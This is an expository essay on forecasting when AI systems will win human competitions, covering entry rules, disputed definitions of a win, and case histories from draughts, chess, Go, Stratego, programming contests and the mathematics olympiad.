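Fantasy football has an even larger field. In Fantasy Premier League, people pick teams of real footballers and score points for how those footballers perform. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) describes a purpose-built AI that came 67,829th of more than 13 million teams in the 2025–26 season, placing it in the top 0.5%. In the first eight rounds of the next season, seven teams that followed the advice of AI chatbots averaged 499 points. The average human scored 502, and the top thousand scored about 75 more. If an AI became as good as the thousand best managers, and one of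 that group always won, it would have about a 0.1% chance of the title each season. It would need almost 700 seasons for an even chance of winning one.

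## When do entry rules, not ability, set the date?

If the rules keep machines out of a competition, the entry factor e is zero and so is the hazard, however strong the best AI is. The same is true if no developer wants to enter. Forecasters have known since at least 1958 that rules could keep machines out.

### The exception in the 1958 prediction

That year the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". This wording is from AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. A recollection in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* places the prediction in a 1956 speech but includes the exception. Marsland and Schaeffer left out the exception in 1990, when they wrote that the forecast was for machines to defeat all humans within ten years.

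The exception matters because "unless" has more than one reading. Suppose a forecaster in 1958 saw a 60% chance that the rules would keep computers out, and a 50% chance that a computer would become champion if they did not. The prediction could then have any of three probabilities:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| A computer becomes champion | 20% |
| A computer becomes champion, given that the rules admit it | 50% |
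| A computer becomes champion or the rules bar it | 80% |

On the last reading, a chess federation could make the forecast come true by voting to exclude computers. A forecaster who means the second reading should say that the forecast is void if a ban comes first.

The exception does not excuse Simon and Newell's failed forecast, because the best programs of 1968 were well below master level and would have lost even if allowed to compete. AGIRecord gives 1997 as the year a computer took the world title, but Kasparov's title was not at stake when he lost to Deep Blue.

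Thirty years later, *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), a paper by the chess machine's developers, made a similar forecast without the exception. It estimated that the best programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year and predicted a computer world champion by 1998 if that continued. The forecast predicted ability very well but was wrong about the title, which a computer still has not won.

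### Chinook and Tinsley

In 1990, a draughts program became the first computer program to qualify for a world championship match in any game. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta had begun writing the program, Chinook, in 1989, and the American Checker Federation let it enter the 1990 US championship, a qualifying event for the world title. Chinook came second, unbeaten, behind the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and drew all four of its games against him.

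The American and English checkers federations refused to sanction Marion Tinsley's match against the program Chinook. *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996) reports that they decided retroactively that computers were ineligible. Tinsley had lost only five games in forty years and was bored with human opponents, so he resigned his title and signed a contract to play Chinook. The federations then hastily created a separate man-machine world championship. They also named Tinsley World Champion Emeritus, since a new human champion would mean little while he was alive. Schaeffer dates the resignation to 1992, but his match report, *Man Versus Machine*, dates the contract to October 1991. Tinsley resigned just before signing, so he more likely resigned in 1991.

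The match took place in London in August 1992. Schaeffer had predicted that Tinsley would win 4–0 or 5–1, not counting draws, and privately feared worse. Tinsley won 4–2, with 33 draws.

Tinsley and Chinook met again in Boston in August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew, citing his health, and Chinook became man-machine champion by forfeit. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer a week later, and he died the following April.

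AI Impacts uses 1994 as the year programs reached the top human level in draughts, but Chinook's six draws that year are weak evidence of this. In 1992, 33 of the 39 games were draws. At that rate, Chinook had a 37% chance of drawing six games in a row without improving. Its other results are more convincing. In 1994 and 1995 it lost only one of nearly 200 games against strong players and programs, and by early 1996 the American federation rated it 80 points above the best human.

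### Which date was the first title?

| Definition | Chinook's first win |
|---|---|
| Southern States Championship, ahead of several grandmasters | July 1994 |
| US championship, tied with Tinsley and Don Lafferty | August 1994 |
| Man-machine world title, by forfeit | August 1994 |
| Man-machine world title, by winning a match | January 1995, against Lafferty |
| The world title that Tinsley held in 1990 | Never |

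August 1994 is the best date for a world title of any kind, because both federations recognised Chinook as man-machine champion. But they had created that competition to keep the program out of the existing championship. University of Alberta's *Competitions* lists the human world championships separately, with matches in 1996. Even Schaeffer's biography, printed with an article on the chess news site ChessBase, wrongly describes the 1994 victory as the "(human) world championship".

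Chinook had also beaten the official human champion, Derek Oldbury, who took over the title after Tinsley resigned. It won their test match in April 1994 by three games to none, with nine draws. If that match had been for the title, the first win would have come four months before the forfeit. Because of the federations' decision, no program ever won that title, although the decision did not affect the play.

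### Computers in human chess tournaments

Chess organisers readily admitted programs while the programs were weak. Schaeffer reports on ChessBase that MacHack won the Class D prize, for low-rated players, at a local tournament in 1967. It played in about half a dozen human events, and the US Chess Federation made it an honorary member.

Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) says Northwestern University's Chess 4.6 won the Minnesota Open and a class B tournament in California in 1976. These details are doubtful, because according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess Program*, the version that won that year's computer championship was still Chess 4.5. The wiki also lists a 5–0 win by Chess 4.6 at Minnesota's Twin Cities Open in 1978, which may be a different event.

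By August 1977 the US chess federation had voted to let computers play in human tournaments, but had not decided whether they could win prize money. Sports Illustrated suggested that computers might have to play in their own tournaments if they came to dominate. At the time, the best programs were no match for masters.

The question of who should get the title came up as soon as programs started winning stronger events. The program Cray Blitz beat the defending champion in the 1981 Mississippi championship. According to a user comment on the Chessgames.com page *Cray Blitz*, the title went to a player who had refused to face the computer. The comment is one person's memory 25 years later, but such refusals were common. Hitech's developers estimated that about a third of players used their right not to play computers.

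Hitech came first in the Pennsylvania championship in 1987, apparently in a tie, and a dispute followed over whether a computer could be state champion. The organisers settled it in the 1988 rules, which allowed a computer to take the title but not the $400 first prize. Hitech won outright that year, with 4.5 points from five games in a field of 46. Ed Formanek, the runner-up, whom it had beaten in the last round, gave it his trophy.

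In November 1988 Deep Thought tied for first with the grandmaster Tony Miles in the Software Toolworks Championship, a tournament in California with a $130,000 prize fund. Hsu, one of its developers, reported in AIList Digest (1988) that it scored 6.5 out of 8 and was not eligible for the prizes because it was a computer. Time also reported the tie. The ban on prize money did not change the standings, but the result counts as a first win only if a shared first place does.

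FIDE adopted a similar restriction as a general rule in 1993. Its *Playing Rules for Computers* do not stop organisers from admitting computers to human tournaments, but a computer can receive only special computer prizes, if there are any. In *No Computers Allowed (TLA)*, members of the US federation's forum say that a computer probably last played a rated tournament game against a human in the United States in June 1995, and that "no computers" is now the default for tournaments. Two chess computers played in a Dutch rapid event in 2018, a practice that ChessBase's *Where chess and football meet* said had long gone out of fashion.

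### Sponsors and invited systems

Organisers may admit a machine that the players do not want if its supplier helps fund the event. In 2000 the Dutch chess federation let a version of the program Fritz into its national championship. According to the Max Euwe Centrum (2020), a Dutch chess centre, ChessBase, the software company that supplied the program, helped raise the prize fund from 16,000 to 40,000 guilders. None of the players really supported the decision, and the winner, Loek van Wely, said that it would have been awful if Fritz had become champion. *Dutch Championship Tournament* lists Fritz with 7 points from 11 games, level with third place and 1.5 points behind van Wely, so the national title was within its reach.

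A sponsor can affect the chance of winning as well as the chance of entry. The computer company Silicon Graphics sponsored the 1992 draughts match and also supplied Chinook's computer, which let the program search up to two moves further ahead than before. Such support can also end. In 1995 the draughts grandmaster Ron King challenged Chinook, but the match was never funded, and Chinook retired from competition.

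In its rules for the 2026 heuristic final, AtCoder announced an exhibition match against an AI agent from OpenAI. First prize was 1,000,000 yen, with a further 600,000 yen, the "Humanity Prevails Award", for a participant who came first and also beat the AI. A human could therefore win the official contest while losing to the AI. No AI could win the official title. OpenAI was almost certain to be allowed to compete for first place in the combined ranking, but other developers had no comparable invitation.

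The Metaculus Cup, by contrast, is open to bot makers in general. A forecaster should count every serious developer in an open contest, but only the invited ones in an exhibition.

The forecaster also has to read the rules for human entrants, because some organisers forbid them to use AI, as tournament chess does. An AI invited to such a contest competes against unaided people. Lifting the ban would probably raise the best human scores and so lower w for a system competing alone.

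### Estimating e from records

It helps to divide e into two parts:

**e = a × d**

Here a is the chance that the rules admit an AI, and d is the chance that at least one developer enters, given that they do. Past decisions by organisers provide a base rate for a:

| Competition | Machine in the official event? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania chess championship, 1988 | Yes | Title, but no prize money |
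| Software Toolworks Championship, 1988 | Yes | No prize money |
| US draughts championship, 1990 | Yes | Could qualify for a world title match |
| World draughts championship, 1991 | No | Separate man-machine title |
| Dutch chess championship, 2000 | Yes | Supplier helped raise the prize fund |
| Metaculus Cup, 2026 | Yes | Ranking, but no prizes |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | No | Exhibition |

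Organisers admitted machines in five of these seven cases, so the rule of succession puts the chance of admission at 6/9, or 67%. For world titles, the count is zero out of three, which gives 1/5, or 20%. Draughts and AtCoder kept machines out of the official contest, and the world chess championship also excludes them. The smaller class is more relevant to a world title, despite having only three cases. Both estimates are probably too high, because histories seldom mention organisers who quietly turned a machine away.

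Entry records provide the estimate for d, and in chess they changed completely within a decade. In 1988 Hitech and Deep Thought each played in at least three human tournaments. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) reports that Deep Thought came joint second at a masters' event in May and joint eighteenth at the US Open in August. Computers apparently entered no rated American events after mid-1995. The forum discussion mentions AlphaZero, so it took place no earlier than December 2017, after some 22 full years without an entry. The rule of succession then gives a 1/24 chance, about 4%, of an entry in the next year. Averaging over the whole period since 1967 would have given a far higher, misleading figure.

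Besides the ban, developers came to have less reason to enter. In the 1980s they needed human opponents to measure their programs' strength, and a good rating helped to sell chess computers. Deep Thought's team could also win a $10,000 prize for a performance above 2500 over 25 consecutive games. Later developers could test their engines against one another. One tournament director on the forum would still admit a computer that met the requirements, but did not expect anyone to bring one. A long run without entries may therefore reflect a low d, a low a, or both, and repealing a ban will not bring entries if developers have lost interest.

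Developers' wishes also affect which programs enter computer-only events, so forecasters can't assume that the best-known program will compete. Richard Greenblatt, who wrote MacHack, the best-known chess program at the time, didn't enter it in the first US computer chess championship in 1970 because he was busy and not very interested in games between computers.

For a current contest, one developer's record may be the best guide. OpenAI took part in AtCoder's heuristic final in both 2025 and 2026, so the rule of succession gives a 3/4 chance that it returns in 2027. That may be too high now that its system has won. Ginsberg retired Dr.Fill in the year of its first win, and IBM never entered Deep Blue in another match after it beat Kasparov. An exhibition victory can remove a developer's reason to seek the official title, so d may fall just when w is highest.

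Forecasters should replace these base rates with new information as soon as it appears. Qualifying is weaker evidence that an AI will be allowed to play than an accepted invitation is, since the draughts federations changed their position after Chinook had earned its match.

### "Would win" and "will win"

When a ban is possible, a forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that an AI would finish first if the organiser admitted it ("would win") and the chance that an AI actually enters and finishes first ("will win"). Organisers have more reason to exclude strong machines than weak ones, so multiplying the first estimate by the chance of entry will probably overstate the second.

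Suppose the best AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one would win 80% of the time if admitted, but the organiser admits it only 25% of the time. A weak one would win 10% of the time, and the organiser admits it 95% of the time. If developers always enter when they can, the figures are:

| Estimate | Chance |
|---|---|
| An AI would win if the organiser had to admit it | 45% |
| The organiser admits it | 60% |
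| Product of the two | 27% |
| The organiser admits it and it wins | 15% |
| It wins, given that the organiser chose to admit it | 25% |

The product is almost twice the true chance of a win, because most of the AIs that get in are weak. The reverse happens when developers choose which systems to enter, since they tend to hold back the weak ones. The last row is the correct w for the formula. It is also the chance that a prediction like Simon and Newell's comes true when no ban stops it, and it is well below the 45% figure for ability.

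While a ban on AI entrants lasts, a forecast that an AI would win if allowed to enter is hard to settle, because the AI never competes for the title. Whoever writes the forecast question has to specify a substitute test, such as an exhibition match against the champion or the same problems under the same time limit. Otherwise two forecasters can agree on every result and still disagree about who was right.

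For a closed title, "will win" depends mainly on when the rules might change. The world chess championship has not opened to machines in the 33 years since FIDE adopted its prize rule. The rule of succession gives a 1/35 chance (about 3%) that it opens in the next year and a 23% chance that it opens within ten years. Both are surely too high, because engines are now so far ahead that people would have no real chance of winning if one were admitted. A reasonable forecast is close to 100% that an engine "would win" the world championship if admitted, and perhaps 1% that one "will win" it by 2036.

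## What counts as a win, and who counts as the winner?

After an AI has competed, someone has to decide whether the result settles the forecast. The factor r covers this decision. Two people can agree about every score and still date the first win years apart, because the phrase "an AI wins" leaves at least eleven points open. The first six below concern the win, and the other five the winner.

1. An official title or an exhibition. In 2025 Ataraxos, a program for the board wargame Stratego, won 38 of 40 exhibition games at the world championship, according to CHIP's *Padł ostatni bastion. AI pokonało ludzkość w grze Stratego* (2026). The title was not at stake. Counting exhibitions makes the date earlier.
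2. First place or a score that would have earned it. Dr.Fill outscored every contestant at the 2021 crossword tournament but was not an official entrant. It had already come first in some simulated tournaments in 2012. Counting scores on old puzzles makes the date nine years earlier, while insisting on an official first place means that Dr.Fill never won.
3. Normal or altered rules. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions at the team video game Dota 2, by two games to none. The teams could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, the characters that players control. OpenAI Five never played a champion team under the full rules, so accepting altered ones makes the date earlier.
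4. A high rank or first place. In October 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on StarCraft II's official ladder, a continuous online ranking. On a ladder of 100,000 people, 200 could still have been ahead of it. Accepting a high rank makes the date earlier.
5. Level terms or a handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top Go player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Programs had beaten the best humans on level terms by 2017. Requiring an AI to win while giving a handicap makes the date later, and letting it receive one makes the date earlier.
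6. One opponent or the whole field. AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. MaNa was about 13th in that year's championship standings, and Korzekwa cautions that the result does not even show that AlphaStar was the stronger player in general. Accepting a single victim makes the date earlier.
7. One system or several pooled. In late 2024, according to *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, ten professional forecasters pooled their answers against a bot "team" that consisted of one bot. Individual errors partly cancel in a pool. Letting AIs pool their answers makes the date earlier, and pooling only the humans makes it later.
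8. An AI alone or a human team using one. In 2005 two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online "freestyle" chess tournament with the help of chess programs, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Crediting such a win to AI makes the date earlier. If the assisted humans count only as rivals, an AI playing alone has to beat a stronger field, which makes it later.
9. A general model or one built for the contest. In 2022 Cicero, which Meta built for the negotiation game Diplomacy, more than doubled its human opponents' average score over 40 games. *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, asks only for an above-average score but excludes models trained for Diplomacy. In December 2025 it stood at 58% for a win by 2028. Excluding specialised systems had already made the date three years later.
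10. A private model or a public one. OpenAI's perfect score at the 2025 ICPC finals depended on an experimental model, which solved the last problem. Requiring a public model makes the date later.
11. Limits on time and computing power. Cicero's games had five-minute turns. *On the Diplomacy AI* argues that this clearly helped the AI, which hardly suffers from time pressure, and expects it to do worse against humans with longer to negotiate. Fast games make the date earlier, and a cap on computing power makes it later.

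A result may have to pass all eleven tests. If it had a 95% chance of passing each one and the outcomes were independent, r would be only 57%. The true figure is probably higher, because a judge who is lenient on one point tends to be lenient on others.

Some questions also depend on who developed the winner, which can be unclear. Wilson and Bash report that the best of 45 bots in one of Metaculus's bot tournaments was a template Metaculus had written. It used OpenAI's o1 model to forecast and another company's service to find news. A bet on which company would win first could have gone to either Metaculus or OpenAI.

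### A two-stone win over KataGo

Shin and KataGo played in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July. Shin lost the first game after a serious mistake, then won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. KataGo could therefore have used at most about 37 minutes in the 221-move final game.

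The Korea Times mentioned the handicap in its opening sentence. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* left it out of the headline and opening lines, and called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. That description needs qualifying, both because of the handicap and because the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without one in 2023, by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes Go positions that beat a strong program but would lose to relative newcomers.

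The margins suggest that KataGo was still much stronger than Shin. The handicap was worth about 18.5 points at the start of the third game. If it was worth the same in the second, KataGo gained about 14 and 7 points on Shin in the two games it lost. This is only a rough measure, because a player who is ahead often gives up points for safety. Shin said after the match that he could not be confident of consistently beating KataGo with a two-stone handicap. A player with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would win a best-of-three match 26% of the time.

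A forecaster who collects past cases from headlines could easily record this match as a human win under equal conditions, so the conditions should go in the same row as the score.

### Four records for one claim

A paper on the online strategy game Generals.io handles these problems unusually well. Two players move armies over a grid, see only the area around their own cells, and try to capture each other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, call their agent superhuman on the strength of four records:

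| Record | Result |
|---|---|
| Official weekly standings | First in all ten, over a two-month period |
| Ratings recalculated from 173,776 ranked games | First under all six settings |
| Games against the whole field | Won 82.5% of 1,147, including 69.6% against humans rated 100 or more |
| Games against the two highest-rated humans | 189–67 and 32–18 |

The records make up for each other's weaknesses. The official table ranks players by a cautious rating, their estimated skill minus three times the uncertainty in that estimate. The uncertainty shrinks as a player plays more games, so a bot that plays constantly can rise without improving. To deal with this, Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's rating from the same starting point.

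The recalculated ratings support the claim less evenly than "first under all six" suggests. Three of the settings use Elo ratings with different values of K, which sets how far one result moves a rating. With K at 10, a rating reflects roughly the last 40 games, and the chance that some other player was rated at least as high is 0.3%. With K at 40, it reflects only about ten games, and the chance is 25%. Straka and colleagues report over 95% confidence in five of the six settings, but in one of those five, only when the comparison is limited to the 571 players with at least 100 games.

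The fourth record is the most convincing. The 189–67 score came against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player of all time. It corresponds to a lead of about 180 Elo points, with a standard error of about 25, compared with at least 100 for Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov. The 32–18 score against the other leading player, shimatetsu, is weaker evidence, since an agent only as strong as shimatetsu would do at least that well 3.2% of the time.

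The four records also overlap. Mithraaaa supplied nearly a quarter of the agent's games against humans during the two months, and Straka and colleagues describe the ten weekly standings as one record, not ten independent tests. The evidence covers only the two-player game, although Generals.io also has team and free-for-all versions. The agent ran on a laptop at the game's normal speed, so play required no unusual hardware. People may still have been at a disadvantage because each turn lasts half a second.

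The main advantage for a forecaster is that all four readings date the achievement to the same few months of 2026. Only a reading that requires a tournament title leaves the date open. The paper is less careful about other games, describing OpenAI Five as superhuman at Dota 2 without mentioning the reduced choice of heroes.

### Five possible dates for Stratego

In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces and hides their identities from the opponent. Ataraxos is far ahead of human players, but the date of its breakthrough depends on which event counts:

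| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| DeepNash, an earlier program, reaches the top three on an online platform | 2022 |
| Ataraxos beats the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer | July 2025 |
| Its developers release a preprint | 10 November 2025 |
| *Nature* publishes the result | 30 September 2026 |
| An AI wins the world championship | Not yet |

Google DeepMind (2022) wrote of "mastering Stratego" when it presented DeepNash. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, replied in effect that earlier efforts had failed to reach the level of top humans. DeepNash reached the top three in April 2022, so AI met the third-place standard more than three years before it met the best-player standard.

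In their Stratego match, Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, drew four and lost one. If the players had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The terms favoured Niemeijer. According to the Ataraxos game archive, the program played a fixed strategy, so he could search for weaknesses and exploit them in later games. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) adds that he had three weeks to do so. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* gives the date of the match.

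Beating one opponent, however good, doesn't show that an AI can beat others. The exhibition games at the world championship provide that evidence. Infobae gives the score as 39–2 instead of 38 wins in 40 games, but the win rate is about 95% either way.

News coverage then made the date less clear again. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026) announced in October that AI had beaten a human at Stratego for the first time. DeepNash must have beaten humans to reach the top three in 2022, and Ataraxos beat Niemeijer at least fourteen months before the article, so someone who dated the breakthrough from news reports would be at least that late.

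### Superhuman at Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, make promises they are free to break, and then move at the same time. The strongest player can lose because the others combine against them, so a match between two players cannot show who is best. Metaculus' *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* is about this game. With 95 forecasters, the median date was 20 November 2025. By about November 2025, with 101 forecasters, the median was 11 July 2027, and the middle half of the probability ran from May 2026 to July 2029.

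Much depends on which version of Diplomacy the question is about. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* explains that players can talk privately between rounds in the full-press game but cannot communicate in the no-press game. Cicero played the full-press version against 82 people and finished in the top 10%, which Meta presented as human-level. Diplodocus, a no-press bot, came first in a 200-game tournament in January 2022, according to a comment by one of its developers on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. A forecaster who accepted the simpler game and took one tournament victory as proof of superhuman play could have dated the event to that month, but those who answered in 2025 evidently applied a stricter standard.

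Bridge has the same problem. An AI beat world champions in 2022, but Clubic points out that the organisers had removed the bidding, the phase in which partners exchange information about their cards.

The date also depends on the word "revealed". For Stratego, the relevant date would probably be November 2025, when the preprint appeared, rather than July, when the match was played, unless it was enough that spectators knew the result. If the question asked when such a system first existed, the answer would be earlier than both dates.

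### One programming milestone, five dates

Suppose a question asks when an AI will first win a top programming contest. With the results already described, five reasonable readings give five answers:

| Reading | First win |
|---|---|
| A gold-medal score at the informatics olympiad | August 2025 |
| Most problems solved at the ICPC finals, outside the official standings, with answers from several models | September 2025 |
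| First place in a regular AtCoder contest | December 2025 |
| First place ahead of all the human finalists at AtCoder's World Tour Finals, in an exhibition | July 2026 |
| The official title at any of these world-level events | None by December 2026 |

The first reading is generous, because a gold medal at the olympiad does not require first place. The last may never be met, because the rules can keep an AI from the title indefinitely, as they did with Chinook in draughts. In June 2026, nine months after OpenAI's perfect score at the ICPC, Metaculus still showed an estimate of 27 October 2027 for its question on AI and competitive programming. The forecasters were evidently applying a stricter standard than that result met.

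### Weighting the readings

When the criteria are unclear, a forecaster can estimate the chance of a win under each reading and weight it by the chance that the judge adopts that reading:

**chance by a date = sum over readings of (chance the judge adopts the reading) × (chance of a win under it by that date)**

This replaces the single factor r and is more precise, because each reading has its own chance of entry and of victory. The next table applies it to the programming question at the end of August 2025, with a deadline of 31 July 2026. The weights are invented. The 50% for the World Tour Finals is the chance of a win in at least one of its two divisions, and is close to what the earlier estimates of 42% and 24% imply. The other chances are guesses, except the one for the olympiad score, because that score already existed.

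| Reading | Judge adopts it | Win by July 2026 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score | 5% | 100% | 5.0% |
| ICPC, outside the standings | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Regular AtCoder contest | 15% | 80% | 12.0% |
| World Tour Finals, exhibition | 35% | 50% | 17.5% |
| Official title | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **47.2%** |

The forecaster should average probabilities in this way, not dates. If one reading may never be met, there is no average date. Leaving that reading out to get an average would assume that the judge is certain to reject it.

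The calculation also assumes that the results do not influence the judge's choice. In practice, people are more willing to accept a victory when it is famous. Suppose the judge would adopt the ICPC reading 40% of the time after an AI win there and 10% of the time otherwise. The judge would still adopt it 25% of the time on average, but the reading now contributes 0.5 × 40%, or 20%, to the total instead of 12.5%. If the other readings keep their relative weights and their chances do not depend on the ICPC result, the total rises to about 55%.

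By December 2026 it was clear that an AI could win a competitive title, but still unclear which win the question's wording would count as the first. With the original weights, there is a 5% chance that the judge dates the first win to August 2025, a 30% chance of September 2025 or earlier, 45% of December 2025 or earlier, and 80% of July 2026 or earlier. The remaining 20% is the chance that only an official title counts.

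The weights can come from the judge's past rulings, examples in the question's background text, or how the same site settled similar questions. Asking the judge is better still. In August 2025, raising the chance of a win at the World Tour Finals from 50% to 70% would have moved the total probability by only seven percentage points. A clear answer from the judge could have moved it from 47% to either 80% or 1%.

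## How did wording decide the bets on mathematics olympiad gold?

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported that no AI system had done so before. Forecasters had been answering questions about this milestone since at least 2021, and each question had its own rules. The two announcements led one prediction market to settle as Yes and another as No, while several other questions stayed open.

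### How the olympiad awards gold

Each country sends up to six students, who work alone on six problems over two days, with 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. Every answer has to be a proof, which graders score from 0 to 7, so the maximum total is 42. According to Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point.

About a twelfth of the contestants get gold medals, so the cutoff varies with the scores. It was 29 points in 2024, when 58 of 609 contestants reached it, and 35 in 2025. An AI that earns no partial credit needs four complete solutions if the cutoff is between 22 and 28, and five if it is between 29 and 35. In the ten years before the 2025 olympiad, four solutions were enough in three years and five were needed in the other seven.

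Only human scores affect the cutoff, so an AI can earn gold more easily than usual in a year when the problems are hard for people but happen to suit machines. An equally good AI can miss even silver if the problems are easy for people but awkward for machines.

### What people forecast

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of AI, argued about the mathematics olympiad in November 2021. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, counting only an AI built before the olympiad in question. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

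In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano recalls first thinking that 2025 was out of reach and giving it less than 4%. He raised this to 8% within a week, after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. He thought machines could probably solve most geometry problems, inequalities in three variables, and many equations whose solutions have to be whole numbers or functions. They might also solve the first problem of each day, which is usually the easiest. In a lucky year these would be enough for gold, even if the AI could make no progress on the hard combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangements. Christiano later estimated that 10–20% of years were lucky in this way.

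That range helps to explain the 8%. Suppose 15% of years are lucky. An AI that could solve only those types of problem would have a 15% chance of gold at one olympiad and a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) of at least one gold at four. The 8% forecast therefore fits either a 53% chance that someone would have such an AI ready for the last olympiad only, or a 17% chance that someone would have it ready for all four.

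Some readers of the post thought 8% was too low. One, who had served on the jury of a harder olympiad, described how specialised programs might score 28 points in a typical year: 14 from two geometry problems, 7 from the easier combinatorics problem, and 7 from algebra or number theory. The reader thought such programs might score 35 on the 2015 problems.

The stake was "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning credibility as a forecaster. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If no AI earned gold, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

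Other forecasters gave similar or lower chances. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level by July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

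Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) asked for a date instead. In October 2024, the median forecast was July 2026, with the middle half of the probability between March 2025 and October 2028. The Metaculus user qumeric posted a similar question about the informatics olympiad, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022). Its 41 forecasters collectively predicted 28 November 2025.

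### From cutoffs and difficulty to a chance of gold

With no partial credit, the calculation has two parts, one for each number of solutions that gold might require:

**chance of gold = P(four are enough) × P(AI solves at least four) + P(five are needed) × P(AI solves at least five)**

Past cutoffs give 0.3 and 0.7 for the first factor in each part. For the other factors, the forecaster needs the AI's chance of solving each problem. Each day typically has one easy, one medium and one hard problem, so three chances are enough. If those chances are 90%, 50% and 10%, the chance that the AI solves both easy and both medium problems but neither hard one is 0.9² × 0.5² × 0.9², or 16%. Adding up all the combinations gives the second row of this table. The solving chances are invented.

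| Chance on easy, medium and hard problems | Solves at least four | Solves at least five | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 5% | 5% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 29% | 4% | 12% |
| 95%, 80%, 30% | 76% | 33% | 46% |

In the second row, about three quarters of the chance of gold comes from years when four solutions are enough. Christiano says his main worry was a fairly traditional theorem prover earning gold in such a year, when the cutoff was 28 or lower.

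The table treats the six problems as independent, which is wrong for an AI that fails on a whole type of problem. Epoch AI found that two of the last ten olympiads had no hard combinatorics problem, five had one, and three had two. An AI that solved everything except hard combinatorics would have solved at least five problems in seven of those years and four in the other three. If the cutoff does not depend on the mix of problems, so that four solved problems still have a 30% chance of earning gold, the AI's chance of gold is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 79%.

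AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialised system, roughly fit this profile. Just before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI gave it a 70% chance of gold, assuming that Google released its results. The Manifold market on the bet, which covered any AI but had a time limit, stood at 45% that month.

### Silver, gold and full marks

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had solved four of that year's six problems. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the olympiad's problem selection committee, graded the proofs and gave them 28 points, one below the cutoff for gold. A score of 28 would have been enough in three of the ten years that Epoch AI counted. Even a gold-medal score would not have settled the bet, because the programs took up to three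 days on some problems and people had first translated the problems into a formal language.

The 2024 result also tested a second forecast, in which Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four olympiads. AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which only five contestants managed. However, Christiano's written procedure chose Problem 3 as the hardest whenever it was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024, and AlphaProof failed on Problem 3. The procedure did what Christiano wanted, since he doubted that machines could solve hard combinatorics, and AlphaProof's proof for Problem 6 was a long, tedious case-by-case analysis.

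In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff, by solving the first five problems. Both used general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the human time limits. Epoch AI had expected less from such models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems and earn bronze or silver. The selection of problems helped the models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes the first five as easy to medium and the sixth as one of only three "brutal" problems since 2000.

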